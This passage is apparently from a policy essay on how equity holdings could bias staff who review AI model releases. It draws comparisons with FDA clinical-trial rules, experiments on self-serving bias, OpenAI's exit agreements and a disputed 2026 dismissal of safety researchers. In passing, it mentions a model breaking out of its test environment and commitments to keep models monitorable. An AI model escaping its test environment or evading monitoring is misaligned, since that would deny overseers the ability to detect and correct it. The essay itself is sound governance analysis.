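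OpenAI filled the post in February 2026 by hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Scandinaro's holdings are not public, but employees who leave a company normally keep their vested shares, so a reviewer who changes jobs can own shares in both their employer and a competitor. The FDA's 2024 draft advises against both kinds of tie for DMC members. The two interests could partly offset each other if one company gains when the other delays a model, but only by chance.

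The value of this equity can change quickly. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in May, including $65 billion of new investment. Excluding that investment, the existing shares rose from $380 billion to about $900 billion in under four months. A researcher who received $240,000 of shares at the February price would have had about $568,000 by the end of May, ignoring any other shares the company issued in between. OpenAI's value also rose, from $500 billion in October 2025, when staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in a tender offer, to $852 billion in March 2026, including $122 billion of new investment.

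Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 each. Staff did not immediately sell all their shares. Figures from Anthropic (2026) show that the company sold about 98% of the shares in the offering. Existing holders sold the other 23.6 million for about $2.0 billion, a small amount compared with employees' holdings, which were worth $232 billion by one estimate. Before the offering, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that the company's filing listed later dates on which more restricted stock might become eligible for resale. Staff whose shares fall under those dates will still own them when the company decides on its next models.

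OpenAI has not listed yet, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected it to do so in 2027. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, listed in June 2026 (Parekh, 2026) and now owns xAI (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*). xAI's staff therefore have a financial interest in a company that also launches satellites and sells internet access. Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have been listed for years, and their staff can usually sell vested shares whenever their company's trading rules allow.

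### Shares in a company that depends on its models

A reviewer at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic could own shares of equal value but have very different amounts at stake. Anthropic earned $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its business is selling access to its models. Alphabet earned more than $100 billion in the same quarter of 2025, most of it from advertising.

Suppose delaying a model by three months would reduce either company's value by $20 billion. If the AI company is worth $1 trillion, its shares fall by 2%, and a reviewer with $1 million of stock loses $20,000. If the diversified company is worth $4 trillion, its shares fall by 0.5%, and a reviewer with the same amount of stock loses $5,000. For the same reason, shares in a start-up with a single drug are more worrying than shares in a company that sells fifty.

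The size of the holding matters as well as the kind of company. In this example, someone with $4 million of the diversified company's stock would also lose $20,000. A long-serving engineer at a large technology company could easily have more at stake than a recent hire at Anthropic. A rule that exempted diversified companies would not account for this, so a better rule would consider how much money a reviewer would gain or lose from the decision.

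Diversification is also becoming less of a protection, because investors now value the large technology companies partly for their AI. Some of these companies also own shares in their competitors. Anthropic announced that when it listed, Google and Microsoft were among seven companies that together bought about $26 billion of its shares in a private sale. Microsoft also holds a large stake in OpenAI. A Microsoft employee who reviews one of Microsoft's own models therefore has a small indirect interest in two of Microsoft's rivals. This interest is probably too small to matter for most employees, but it shows how hard it would be to apply the FDA's advice on competitors to AI companies.

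### OpenAI's exit agreements

A private company largely controls when its staff can sell their shares. In 2024, OpenAI employees discovered that the company had also claimed a right to take back equity they had already earned.

OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing this restriction. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity. At the time, this equity consisted of profit participation units, which entitled holders to a share of the company's future profits. Many people at OpenAI had no reason to expect such a condition.

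Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He said the equity he stood to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the day after Vox's report. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published details of corporate documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. His signature means that the provision was not just an error by whoever prepared the exit paperwork, though it doesn't prove that he had read every clause.

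The documents also let the company exclude former employees from tender offers, which were the main way to sell the units. Exclusion could hurt almost as much as cancelling the units. Someone who left on bad terms might have kept equity worth millions of dollars on paper but been unable to sell any of it.

OpenAI changed its position within about a week of the first report. It told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and removed the clause from its standard exit paperwork. In June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI would also give current and former staff the same limits on sales in tender offers. Some earlier offers had set a lower limit for former staff.

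OpenAI is not known to have taken anyone's vested equity, but the threat alone could still have influenced people. A reviewer who wanted to resign over an unsafe release and explain why in public would have had to risk most of their savings. This is a different problem from wanting the share price to rise, because the reviewer could lose their equity even if the price never moved. A trial's sponsor has no comparable hold over a DMC member who follows the FDA's advice, since the member has no shares to take away.

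Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024, it acknowledged that some of its past severance agreements contained promises not to criticise the company, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. It now commits not to impose such promises in a way that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Any employee who is bound by one may disclose that it exists.

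OpenAI's reforms protect people who leave with vested equity, but employees who lose their jobs can still lose their unvested equity. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had all worked on safety. It said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns, which the researchers dispute. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company's communication about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak and colleagues are hardly neutral, and employers do need to protect confidential information. But if their former colleagues are afraid, that could affect what staff reviewers are willing to write, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

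### Which trial body do these groups resemble?

The FDA also accepts that a drug sponsor's own staff look for harm. According to its 2024 draft, the sponsor's internal safety management team may be able to recognise a danger from a single case of a condition such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction so rare that one case can suggest the drug caused it. Only a comparison of the trial groups can suggest that the drug causes harms such as heart attacks, and the FDA wants a DMC or another independent entity to make that comparison.

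AI reviewers deal with both kinds of evidence. If a model breaks out of its test environment, a single record of what it did may show the problem, and an employee can recognise it as well as an outsider can. It is much harder to tell whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, because a determined person could find some of the information without it. Evaluators may need to compare people with and without the model, then decide whether the difference is large enough to matter. By the FDA's reasoning, independence is most useful for this second kind of evidence.

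The draft also distinguishes the sponsor's safety groups, which advise on reports to the FDA without seeing whether the drug works, from a DMC, which weighs harms against benefits and can recommend stopping the trial. The FDA notes that a DMC may need stronger evidence to recommend stopping than a safety group needs to recommend a report.

At an AI developer, staff both assess a model's risks and advise on whether to release it. Anthropic has to explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend that the company deploy a model or hold it back until it has better safeguards. The reviewers are employees, like a trial sponsor's internal safety team, but the company asks them the broader question that a data monitoring committee (DMC) answers.

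Reviewers of AI releases may also be less separate from the product than the FDA wants a sponsor's safety groups to be from the trial. Neither Anthropic's procedures for Risk Reports nor OpenAI's rules for the Safety Advisory Group require reviewers to have had no part in building the model. Including the people who trained a model has a practical benefit, because they often know best where its tests could mislead. But they could share that knowledge and then leave, like a sponsor's staff at a DMC meeting.

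In a clinical trial, the company's internal safety team is one of several groups that oversee safety. An ethics committee reviews the risks before the trial starts and can continue to review them while it runs. The riskiest trials usually have a data monitoring committee (DMC), and a regulator decides whether the company can sell the drug. AI developers have no real counterpart to the ethics committee, because nobody outside the company has to approve a model's training or testing in advance.

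OpenAI and Anthropic have the beginnings of a counterpart to the data monitoring committee (DMC). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. Anthropic's external reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, but it requires a full review only in limited circumstances, and the reviewers' comments may arrive after it has made its decision. These outsiders don't decide whether to release a model, but a DMC only makes recommendations too. The bigger difference is that a DMC normally reviews the data throughout the trial, while it is still possible to prevent some of the harm.

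The AI counterpart to the regulator is weaker still. OpenAI now explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but not to wait for approval before a release. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But companies do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and a withdrawal order would do little about one whose weights people had already downloaded.

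## How equity could change a release judgment

A rough calculation can show how much a reviewer stands to lose by opposing a release, but not whether the prospect of losing money changes what people conclude from evidence. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on that question.

### What a delay costs the reviewer

If delaying a model would cut the company's value by a fraction d, a reviewer holding equity worth E would lose E × d from the delay. With $5 million of equity and a 4% fall, the loss would be $200,000.

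But one reviewer rarely decides whether a release goes ahead. If the company would make the same decision whatever this reviewer wrote, opposing the release has no effect on the reviewer's shares. The expected cost of opposing it is therefore the loss multiplied by p, the chance that this reviewer's view decides the outcome. If p is 0.2, the expected cost is 0.2 × $5 million × 0.04, or $40,000.

All three numbers are illustrative, and d is the hardest to estimate. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 4% fall is $40 billion. That seems too much for a two-week delay, but it is possible if a competitor uses the time to win over large customers. Investors might never hear about a short delay, and then d would be close to zero. It could even be negative if investors took the delay as a sign that the company was well run.

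A 10% fall in Merck's share price would have cost the family of the VIGOR board's chair about $7,300. The same percentage fall would cost the reviewer with $5 million in equity about $500,000.

| Hypothetical reviewer | Equity (E) | Loss if a delay cuts the price by 4% (E × d) | Chance of deciding the matter (p) | Expected cost of opposing release (p × E × d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent hire who runs tests | $240,000 | $9,600 | 0.02 | $192 |
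| Senior member of a review group | $5 million | $200,000 | 0.2 | $40,000 |
| Co-founder who shares the final decision | $1 billion | $40 million | 0.5 | $20 million |

Senior people usually own more equity and have more say, so the expected cost rises steeply with rank. A rule covering only the people who run the tests would miss nearly all of the money. Testers still matter, because a tester may be the only person who knows how hard they tried to make the model do something dangerous.

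Enlarging the group lowers p for each member but doesn't remove the problem. Unrelated biases among ten reviewers would partly cancel out, but if all ten own shares in the same company, their biases probably favor the same decision.

### What the formula leaves out

A loss of $200,000 matters much more to someone whose shares are nearly all they own than to someone with $50 million in other investments. Kokotajlo's OpenAI equity was about 85% of his family's net worth, so even a modest fall in its value would have been serious for him.

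The effect of equity also depends on when the reviewer can sell. Suppose the reviewer can sell $1 million of shares in a tender offer next month but has to keep the other $4 million for two years. If a delay lowers the price by 4% and the price recovers within a year, the reviewer loses $40,000 on the sale and nothing on the rest, whereas the formula would have given a loss of $200,000. This reviewer has a reason to want the bad news to come out after the tender offer, which is a different bias from wanting the model released. Vesting dates can have a similar effect, since someone who plans to leave once a large grant vests cares most about the price around then.

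Options make the holder more sensitive to the share price. Suppose an employee has options to buy shares at $50 and the shares trade at $60, so exercising an option gains $10. If the share price falls by 4%, to $57.60, the gain falls by 24%, to $7.60.

The biggest omission is that an unsafe release could also damage the company. Suppose releasing the model now carries a chance q of an accident that would cut the company's value by a fraction D, and that a delay would remove this danger. Releasing then costs the reviewer E × q × D on average, while delaying costs E × d. Delay is financially better for the reviewer only if q × D is greater than d. Because both costs are proportional to E, a larger holding increases the difference between them but does not change which option is financially better.

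If an accident would halve the share price and a delay would lower it by 4%, the chance of an accident has to exceed 8% before shareholders benefit financially from delay. Even if the accident would make the shares worthless, the chance has to exceed 4%. People who might die in the accident would presumably want the company to wait at a much lower chance. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, but the harm to other people has no such limit.

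Equity can encourage caution, because reviewers who own shares have a good reason to stop a release that is likely to end in an expensive scandal. It gives them much less reason to guard against unlikely disasters, harms that nobody could trace to the company, and harms that would happen after they had sold their shares.

### How an honest reviewer could become biased

Equity is more likely to influence how reviewers read the evidence without their noticing than to make them knowingly change a safety judgment, which few would do for $40,000.

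Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps novices with a laboratory procedure relevant to biological weapons. Volunteers using the model complete 46% of the steps, and those using only the internet complete 38%. It is unclear whether the difference is real or due to chance, and whether it is large enough to matter. A reviewer who hopes the model is safe looks for flaws in the test and finds that the volunteers with the model had slightly more laboratory experience. The criticism is legitimate, but the reviewer might never have checked the volunteers' experience if both groups had scored 38%.

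Selective checking can do a lot of damage even when every check is reasonable. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each test has a 30% chance of wrongly suggesting that it is safe. If the reviewers accept a reassuring result but repeat the test after an alarming one and believe the second result, the model passes 51% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3). If they allow a second repeat, it passes about 66% of the time. Nobody has falsified anything, and someone reading the records would see a team that took extra care over alarming results.

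Reviewers may also loosen the standard after seeing the result. Before the test, they may have agreed that the model must not give "significant" help. Afterwards, eight percentage points may seem modest, especially beside a competitor's model already on sale that gives nearly as much help. The judgment then depends heavily on the comparison, and people tend to choose comparisons that suit them. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes a survey in which Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein asked teachers' unions and school boards which other districts were comparable to theirs for setting pay. The researchers concluded that the choices reflected a self-serving bias. Autor notes that this was not an experiment and that some negotiators may have answered strategically.

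Reviewers' expectations can also affect how they gather evidence. Autor summarises an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which people questioned suspects about a mock theft of $100. The researchers told some interrogators that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that 20% were. These figures substantially affected whom the interrogators believed guilty after the interview. Observers who only heard recordings judged 40% of suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt, against 30% when the interrogator had expected innocence, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Testing an AI model is a little like an interrogation, since the result depends on how long and how cleverly the tester tries to get a dangerous answer. A tester who expects the model to be safe may stop too early, and later readers of the report can't easily tell if this happened.

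### Experiments on people who have a side

The best-known experiments on self-serving judgment use a legal dispute. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, divided 98 business students into pairs and gave everyone the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student in each pair played the plaintiff, suing for $100,000, and the other the defendant. They had 30 minutes to settle, and each lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. If they failed, they were bound by a ruling that a judge had already made from the same material. The results counted towards the students' grades.

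Before negotiating, each student guessed what the judge had awarded and earned a reward if the guess was close. In the 26 pairs that received no further help, plaintiffs guessed on average $21,783 more than defendants, a gap equal to about 70% of the judge's award of $30,560. About a third of these pairs failed to settle.

These guesses couldn't change the judge's ruling, and students lost a reward if they guessed badly. In the formula, p was zero, so a person following the incentives would have guessed as accurately as possible, but the students were still biased. This suggests the $40,000 in the worked example may be the wrong number to worry about. A reviewer who stands to lose $200,000 if the model turns out to be dangerous has a reason to hope it is safe, however little say they have in the decision.

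The bias seems to arise while people are reading. In an earlier version of the experiment, which Autor also describes, some participants learned which side they were on before reading the case, and others only after reading it and making their predictions. The researchers expected more bias in the first group, because it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews this and related studies and concludes that the bias results from selective evaluation of information. An AI safety reviewer who owns shares in the company always knows about that stake before reading the first test report.

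More information doesn't necessarily reduce bias. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) studied simulated disputes where failure to agree led to a strike, and found that extra background information made negotiators' views of a fair outcome more self-serving. Presumably it gave each side more points in its favour. Reports on frontier models often contain dozens of tests, so a reviewer has plenty of choice about what to emphasise.

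People don't need long to adopt a side, either. In *Extension*, Holger Spamann (2020) describes assigning law students to roles in a mock Supreme Court argument. After 40 minutes or less with the case, more than 50% of the students assigned to the petitioner, the party bringing the appeal, predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those assigned to the other side. Students playing justices fell in between. Reminding students that a prediction requires a more neutral view than advocacy did not reduce the bias.

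Some studies come closer to a reviewer's job by asking people with an assigned side to judge impartially. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment by Simon and colleagues in which participants expected to help a judge draft an opinion after the judge had already decided the case. Their assigned roles still biased their own verdicts, and they came to see the evidence as fitting together in support of their side. A reviewer who had gone through the same process would find the case for release more coherent than it was, and would defend it sincerely.

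Auditors are probably the closest comparison, because a company pays them to judge its own accounts. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that professional auditors favour the firms that hire them. The paper also reports two experiments in which people first took a side over what a company was worth and then had to value it impartially. Arguing for a side biased their later valuations, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their public statements were consistent with their private judgments, which suggests that they believed their own biased assessments.

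Moore and colleagues suggest that people more easily recall arguments they have made themselves. An auditor who has told a client how the audit firm can help it succeed will remember those reasons when judging whether the client is likely to go bankrupt. An AI researcher who spent the spring telling customers or job candidates how careful the company is might have the same problem when reviewing its model in the summer.

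### What reduces the bias, and what the experiments leave open

Telling people about the bias does very little to reduce it. When Babcock and colleagues informed disputants about it in an earlier study, the bias stayed just as large and pairs were no more likely to settle. The disputants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Conflict-of-interest training at an AI company could easily have the same result.

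Asking people to write down the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. In *Creating Convergence*, 23 pairs did this before making their predictions. The average gap between plaintiffs and defendants fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and 96% of the pairs settled, compared with 65% of the others. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that some students may have guessed what the experimenters wanted. Still, a developer could easily ask every reviewer to write the best case against release before forming a view. Anthropic has a similar practice, but it asks colleagues, rather than the writer, to criticise a draft.

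It is less clear that the exercise would work for someone with $5 million at stake. None of these experiments compared a small financial stake with a very large one. They mostly compared people on opposite sides, and each side came with a role as well as a reward. They are good evidence that having a side biases people, but they can't show how much more biased a reviewer with $5 million of shares would be than a colleague with $50,000, or with none.

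Most of the participants were also students, but experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. Stark and Milyavsky report that earlier research found overconfidence and self-serving judgments of fairness in lawyers as well as law students. Babcock and colleagues doubt that people would learn from experience, because a litigant who loses repeatedly can always blame unfair judges. AI reviewers may get even less useful feedback, since they may never discover that a model they blocked was safe, and the harm from a dangerous model they released may take months to appear.

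No published study appears to have tested AI safety reviewers for bias, with or without equity. A developer could do so by giving its staff identical test results and telling half of them that the model belonged to a competitor. This would show whether staff favor their own company's model, but not whether any bias comes from their shares or from loyalty to the company.

### Evidence from executives and doctors

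Field studies involve real money, but they can rarely show cause and effect. In *The Impact of Performance-Based Compensation on Misreporting* (2006), Burns and Kedia found that companies were more likely to misreport their accounts when the chief executive's stock options were more sensitive to the share price. They found no significant link for the executive's shares, restricted stock, or salary and bonus. Options may differ because the holder gains when the share price rises but has limited losses when it falls.

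The evidence on executives is mixed, however. In a later paper, *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (2010), Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker matched chief executives whose companies and contracts were similar in other respects. They found no positive association between equity incentives and accounting irregularities, and some evidence of fewer irregularities where the incentives were stronger. Misreporting also hurts shareholders once discovered, so this evidence may apply better to scandals that would damage the company than to harms that fall on outsiders.

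The evidence on doctors is more consistent, although the payments are small. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) linked drug companies' payments to doctors with prescriptions for four branded drugs. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who received a single meal promoting a drug chose it over alternatives in the same class more often than doctors who received none. For one blood pressure drug, the odds of prescribing it were 70% higher.

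This association doesn't show that the meals changed prescribing. Doctors who already liked a drug may have been more willing to attend a lunch about it, and companies may have invited those most likely to prescribe it. If the meals did have an effect, the doctors may have felt grateful or simply remembered the company's arguments. A $20 lunch can't have mattered to them financially. An effect from such small gifts would fit the experiments, in which small rewards and an assigned side were enough to produce a bias. It would also mean that cutting a reviewer's equity by 99%, from $5 million to $50,000, might reduce the bias by much less than 99%. Studies of how FDA advisers with financial ties voted are closer to release decisions than the experiments or the research on meals.

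### An argument among safety staff

In 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who had worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a post about his decision to join Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He wrote that technology like Anthropic's had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that holding equity could make an employee less willing to push for things that would hurt the company commercially.

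A commenter asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking the equity at all, arguing that someone whose job includes evaluating a model should make sure they won't lose huge sums by finding that further training or deployment is unsafe. Carlsmith had mentioned that he already owned shares in other companies that would gain from AI. The commenter thought that people with influence over risk assessments should ideally sell those shares too, but considered them a less serious problem because employees usually have far more influence over their own company's value.

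Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real and divided it into two problems. Equity can bias what people believe about a model's safety, and it can give them different interests from everybody else even when their beliefs are accurate. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer who correctly puts the chance of a disaster at 3% still has a financial reason to favour release if a delay would cost 4% of the company's value. Better evidence or a debiasing exercise would not remove that incentive, because the reviewer hasn't made a mistake about the facts.

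He still planned to accept the equity for the time being and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. The sums were large enough that he didn't want to turn them down casually. He could give some of the money away, and he also valued financial security, the freedom to choose his later work, and being able to help his family. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He also asked whether safety staff should receive cash instead.

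Another Anthropic employee, who also held equity, thought the concern was mostly misplaced. This employee could not remember ever thinking about the effect on the shares when arguing inside the company for commercially costly measures. The employee admitted to being biased by friends and colleagues, a secure and prestigious job, and the wish not to hurt people's feelings, among other things, but equity seemed a tiny part of this. The employee estimated that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco has perhaps ten times as much influence on a person's views about AI as equity does.

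A third person replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is weak evidence that it has no effect. The employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to be convinced, but privately remained confident. The experiments support the third person's reply. The disputants who learned about self-serving bias also felt sure they didn't have it, and the auditors' study suggests that biased people believe what they report.

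The experiments don't refute the employee's main claim, though. They show that people can't reliably tell whether they are biased, but not that equity is a stronger source of bias than colleagues are. If anything, Spamann's results suggest that belonging to a side has a strong effect even when little money is involved. Equity may still do harm, and as another commenter argued, someone whose friends all work at the company has reason both to avoid equity and to plan for the social pressure. A company can also change how it pays people much more easily than it can change whom they like.

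The employee also argued that giving up their equity would barely change their incentive. They had made a binding pledge to donate half of their shares, and expected their colleagues to donate far larger sums to similar causes. An employee who cares about those causes wants Anthropic's shares to do well whether or not they own any. This may be right for some people, and it also makes the conflict harder to solve, because a reviewer with no equity could still hope for billions of dollars in donations that depend on the share price.

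One argument for reviewers owning shares is that a warning can be more persuasive when it costs the person giving it money, and colleagues may listen more readily to someone who will lose along with them. One commenter thought this could work inside the company but not with the public, since outsiders often can't tell what is in a company's interest. Many people, for instance, dismiss warnings about human extinction as advertising for AI. The argument also applies only to warnings. If a reviewer concludes that a model is safe, owning shares makes that conclusion less credible.

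### Salary, colleagues and the fear of losing the job

Carlsmith noted that a reviewer with no equity could still be biased, for instance because they don't want to risk a cash salary by annoying people. Suppose a reviewer earns $400,000 a year in cash, would need a year to find a similar job, and thinks that opposing an important release carries a 5% chance of dismissal. The expected cost of opposing it is $20,000 even if the reviewer owns no equity, half of the $40,000 in the equity example. A dismissed reviewer would also lose any unvested equity, so for many employees the salary and equity incentives are hard to separate in practice.

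Equity and dependence on a job can push an employee in different directions. Equity rewards whatever raises the company's value, while an employee who depends on the job has reason to do what managers want, which might be a cautious report if they are worried about a model. Vested shares that an employee can sell may even make the employee more independent, because someone with $5 million in the bank can afford to resign. An employee with no shares, no savings and a large mortgage has no equity conflict but may find it much harder to tell the chief executive that a launch should wait.

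Loyalty can bias people even when their income isn't at stake. Babcock and colleagues describe a study in which Hastorf and Cantril asked Princeton and Dartmouth students to count the fouls in a rough football game between the two universities. Each university's students counted more fouls by the opposing team than that team's own supporters did. A developer's staff have worked on the model for months alongside people they respect, and some of their loyalty would remain even if the company changed how it paid them.

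OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni, which became public on 1 October 2026, shows why employees might worry about their jobs, although the two sides disagree about what happened. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct that included several violations, but it did not disclose the specific reasons. It did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face incident or to communication with METR, the nonprofit evaluator it had brought in to investigate the incident.

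Korbak had been METR's technical contact for that investigation. He said OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and he replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that while the investigation was under way, the company was still developing its policies for it, and that he had made every effort to follow those policies as they stood at the time.

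Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. Korbak and colleagues add that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and believed senior people at OpenAI supported the work. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

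ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI rejects this, saying it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

OpenAI has not published its findings, perhaps partly because they concern individual employees, so outsiders can't settle this dispute from the public statements. Neither side has suggested that equity played a part, and nothing in their accounts indicates that it did.

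Wang interpreted the dismissals as a message to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. Nobody has published a survey of what the staff think. But a reviewer who doesn't know what outside contact is allowed may avoid asking an outside expert about a worrying result, and the release judgment would then rest on less evidence. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help honest reviewers even if OpenAI was entirely right about the three, and would not require changing what reviewers own.

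## Disclosure of reviewers' holdings

Disclosure would also let reviewers keep their shares. It is the least burdensome of the four remedies, which is probably one reason companies and governments like it so much. Whether it helps depends on who gets the information and what they can do with it.

### Telling the company, a regulator or the public

A developer knows how much equity it has granted each reviewer, but it may not know how many shares the reviewer has sold, whether they own shares in a competitor, or whether they plan to sell next month. If reviewers disclose this, the developer could give a review to someone with less at stake or ask the reviewer to reschedule a sale. But the managers who read the disclosures often own more shares than the reviewers, so they may be slow to see a holding as a problem. A director who owns no shares would probably judge the disclosures better.

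A regulator can use a disclosure form to decide what to check. If it has the legal power, it can ask for the test records, have somebody repeat a test, or refuse to rely on the result. The public can do much less. Customers can trust a conclusion less, and outside researchers can read the published evidence more closely, but neither group can inspect results the company keeps private. Public disclosure might still work indirectly, if a developer would be embarrassed to admit that the person who cleared its model had $20 million at stake in the release.

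### The FDA's rules for clinical investigators

The US already has financial disclosure rules, known as Part 54, for the people who carry out clinical trials. They appear in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, as *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (1998), and the FDA's notice set 2 February 1999 as the date they took effect. The rules cover investigators who directly treat or evaluate participants in the main trials behind an application to sell a product, along with their spouses and dependent children, but not members of data monitoring committees (DMCs).

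For each investigator, the company applying to sell the product must either certify that there is nothing to disclose or describe the interest.

| Interest | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|
| Equity in an unlisted sponsor | Any amount, including options |
| Equity in a listed sponsor | More than $50,000 |
| Other payments from the sponsor, such as consulting fees | More than $25,000, leaving out the cost of running trials |
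| A patent, royalty agreement or similar stake in the product | Any |
| Pay that could be higher if the trial goes well | Any |

Both dollar limits apply during the study and for a year afterwards. The extra year makes it harder for a sponsor to hide a reward by giving it after the trial ends, which the FDA's advice on DMCs doesn't address. The FDA hasn't changed either figure since 1998, so inflation has made the limits stricter. The $73,000 of Merck stock in the VIGOR case, which the public learned about years later, would have exceeded the limit if the rules had covered monitoring boards.

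The company must also describe any steps it took to reduce bias. The FDA then considers the size and type of the interest, including how much its value could rise if the product is approved. It also considers the study's design, so a $200,000 shareholding is less worrying if the investigator didn't know which patients got the drug, or if someone else measured the results.

If the FDA still has serious doubts, it can audit the investigator's data, ask the company for further analyses or another independent study, or disregard the original study. It may also refuse to accept an application that lacks the forms, unless the company certifies that it made a proper effort to get the information and explains why it couldn't. The company submits all of this to the FDA, and Part 54 does not require anyone to publish it.

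Under Part 54, a company sponsoring a trial must identify any investigator who is its own employee, but it doesn't have to disclose that investigator's shares, presumably because the FDA regards the job itself as an obvious enough conflict. An AI regulator that copied Part 54 word for word would therefore not learn what shares an AI company's staff reviewers own.

Dropping the exemption would extend the rule to almost everybody. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, the $50,000 limit is about 600 shares. OpenAI is unlisted, so a single share would be enough.

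Some of the FDA's remedies would also work badly for AI reviewers. The FDA can ask a company to reanalyze a trial without one investigator's patients, which is informative if most of the other investigators have no stake. Leaving out one AI reviewer would leave the judgment to colleagues who also own the company's shares. Repeating a test would work better, and the disclosure forms could help a regulator choose which one. It seems sensible to start with a test run by someone who is about to sell $1 million of stock.

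### What AI developers and AI laws ask for

Anthropic's policy has no provision for staff reviewers to declare their holdings, either privately or in the company's published risk reports. It also allows the company to redact those reports to protect individuals' privacy. OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini did not name the members of the company's Safety Advisory Group, so readers could not have looked up their finances.

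Anthropic's stock market listing may lead to more disclosure of reviewers' holdings than its safety policy does. US securities law requires the directors and senior executives of listed companies to report their shares and, usually within two business days, their trades. This rule covers the chief executive, but the Responsible Scaling Officer only if that person is also a director or legally counts as a senior executive. The staff who run the tests and draft the reports don't have to file anything.

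California's AI law requires a safety framework and transparency reports and protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but none of its requirements cover reviewers' finances. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes a bit closer by encouraging companies to give risk-assessment staff enough independence and suitable incentives to judge without bias, though it does not call for disclosure of what those staff own.

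New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement covers the company's identity and contact details, plus its ownership if it is privately or closely held (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). It might reveal a founder's large stake in a private company, but probably not a researcher's 4,800 shares.

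Even without a new law, the responsible office might be able to make the statement more useful by adding a question about reviewers' holdings. Under the N.Y. General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, the statement must contain all the information that the office requires, and developers must renew it at least every two years. A developer could well argue, however, that such a question goes beyond what the legislature intended.

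### Advice about a jar of coins

The best-known experiment on disclosure suggests that it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) paired advisers with people who had to guess the value of the coins in a jar. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The 147 participants were students, and the six jars held about $18 on average. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. The guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and received a suggested value from an adviser.

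All guessers earned more for accurate guesses, as did some advisers. Other advisers earned more when the guess was too high. In half of the groups with this conflict of interest, guessers saw a note in large bold type under the advice explaining how the adviser was paid.

| Average result | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
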